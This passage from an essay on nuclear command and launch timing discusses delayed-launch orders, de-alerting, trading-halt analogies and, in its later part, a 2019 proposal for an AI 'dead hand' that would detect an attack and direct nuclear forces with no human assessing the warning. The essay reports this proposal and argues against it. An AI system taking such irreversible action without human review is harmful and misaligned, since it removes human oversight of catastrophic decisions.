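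The president would order a response to begin a few hours later, using submarine missiles, bombers that had taken off immediately and any land-based missiles that survived. If the warning turned out to be false, the president would cancel the order. If the attack was real and killed the president, the forces would carry it out.

Most proposals for delay address only the danger of launching on a false warning. Winnefeld was equally worried about a president who was too uncertain to respond to a real attack. After watching many exercises, he thought such uncertainty was highly likely. A delayed order would help with both problems. It would also reduce what an enemy could gain from killing the president quickly, provided the enemy knew that the option existed.

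Under Winnefeld's plan, the launch would go ahead if no further order arrived, whereas bombers under Positive Control returned home in that case. He accepted that this could end in disaster if a false warning led to a presidential order and then either the whole command system failed or the president was incapacitated with no successor at hand, but he called the odds minuscule.

The odds of a false warning and a communications failure happening together are minuscule only if the two are unrelated. In 1961 a single fault alarmed Strategic Air Command (SAC) and cut the lines its officers would have used to check. Contact returned after four minutes, so a delay of several hours would have outlasted that failure. But a cyberattack that faked a warning might also be designed to keep the network down. Half an hour is usually enough to learn whether warheads have landed, so the length of the delay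 should depend mostly on how long it could take to restore communications.

The plan might need new procedures more than new equipment, because an emergency action message already includes a launch time and the American system already has messages for ending strikes. Submarines would have to keep listening for a cancellation throughout the delay.

Winnefeld expected two objections. The first was that bombers already provide a response that commanders can recall. He answered that bombers are a small part of the force, are rarely on alert and might not survive. The second was that the land-based missiles could then be scrapped. He replied that they are still needed as a backup and for an immediate response. He did not discuss whether a president might order a delayed strike too readily because it seemed reversible. His plan also would not stop a president who was certain that a false warning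 was real, since the immediate option would remain.

### Lowered alert and trading halts

Taking missiles off alert would rule out an immediate launch. Crews could disable the launch circuits in the silos, or the military could store warheads apart from the missiles, so that a launch would take hours or days to prepare. The delay would then not depend on anyone's judgment during an alarm.

Chambers and colleagues opposed giving up prompt launch. They argued that Russia is less likely to attempt a disarming strike if it cannot be sure of destroying the land-based missiles before they launch, and that giving up the option would signal to enemies and allies that it could. They also considered a mass launch without a real threat extremely unlikely, partly because officials had identified every past false warning.

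Sagan's point that a lucky system would have the same record weakens the argument from past alarms. The argument about deterrence is better, but its proponents consider a disarming strike the least likely of the dangers they examined, and submarines on patrol would survive it. A race to restore readiness in a crisis seems a more serious objection, because each side would see the other's preparations and might fear being slower.

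Stock exchanges have tried planned pauses in a less dangerous setting. After the Dow Jones index fell 22.6 percent on October 19, 1987, the New York Stock Exchange introduced a one-hour halt after a 250-point fall and a two-hour halt after a 400-point fall. On May 6, 2010, the index lost almost 1,000 points and regained most of that within half an hour. The main futures contract began to recover after an automatic pause of only five seconds. Regulators then added pauses for individual stocks and revised the rules for the whole market. Falls of 7 and 13 percent in the S&P 500 index now normally stop trading for 15 minutes each, and a fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day.

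The five-second pause shows that even a short delay can be useful if new information or new buyers arrive during it. An exchange can make all traders stop at once, but in a nuclear crisis an adversary might keep its missiles flying through the pause, or attack because of it. Even in markets, a halt can cause the rush it is meant to prevent. China abandoned its trading-halt rule within a week in January 2016, after traders hurried to sell before trading stopped.

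### The case that the chain is already too slow

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who both taught nuclear strategy to the military, thought the United States had the opposite problem. Their 2019 article "America Needs a 'Dead Hand'" argued that new weapons were causing "attack-time compression". They quoted a RAND engineer who thought a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles might arrive with even less warning.

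They saw four options for the United States. It could build forces able to absorb a first strike, including land-based missiles on trucks and trains. It could attack first when intelligence showed that an enemy was about to strike. It could place similar weapons near its adversaries to push them into negotiations. Or it could build an AI system that would detect an attack, choose among responses the president had approved beforehand and direct the forces.

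In the AI version, the human decision would come before the warning, and no person would assess the warning when it arrived. Lowther and McGiffin admitted that AI's failures were "numerous" and that a machine can't learn nuclear war by repetition, as it can a board game. They said they cared less about which option the country chose than about the shrinking time to respond.

The reaction was mostly hostile. General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's AI center and strongly favored military AI, said that nuclear command and control was the one area where he would pause. Replying to critics that October, Lowther wrote that some denied that the new weapons seriously threatened America's ability to strike back. He complained that skeptics expected perfection from AI but not from people, and he expected AI's limits at the time to be temporary. AI has improved enormously since then, but even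 a very capable system could receive false data, as NORAD's displays did in 1979, and no officer would be there to check it by telephone.

Chambers and colleagues had looked at the same weapons two months before the article appeared, and they also thought a surprise attack on the leadership was the most worrying case for decision time. They proposed better sensors, to give the president a few more minutes to escape, and communications that would survive. This seems better than an automatic response. Lowther and McGiffin disliked the idea of absorbing a first strike because many Americans would die, but an automatic response to an attack already under way would not stop the warheads in flight. It might destroy missiles that the enemy had not yet fired, but otherwise it would mainly make retaliation more certain, which submarines can do without acting in six minutes. An attack that kills the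 president before any order, immediate or delayed, is a harder problem, because surviving submarines would then need a successor who could reach them.

A government might also remove the human delay to threaten others. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes an experiment with British members of parliament and the general public. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia and was threatening a nuclear attack on NATO countries that came to its aid. They found the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when Russia had automated it. People answering a survey are not deciding in a real crisis, and Russia would first have to convince its opponents that nobody in Moscow could stop the launch. Still, the result suggests that a leader could see human hesitation as a weakness and want to remove it. The narrow promise that Biden and Xi made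 would rule out such a system, which is a good reason to ask Russia to make the same promise.
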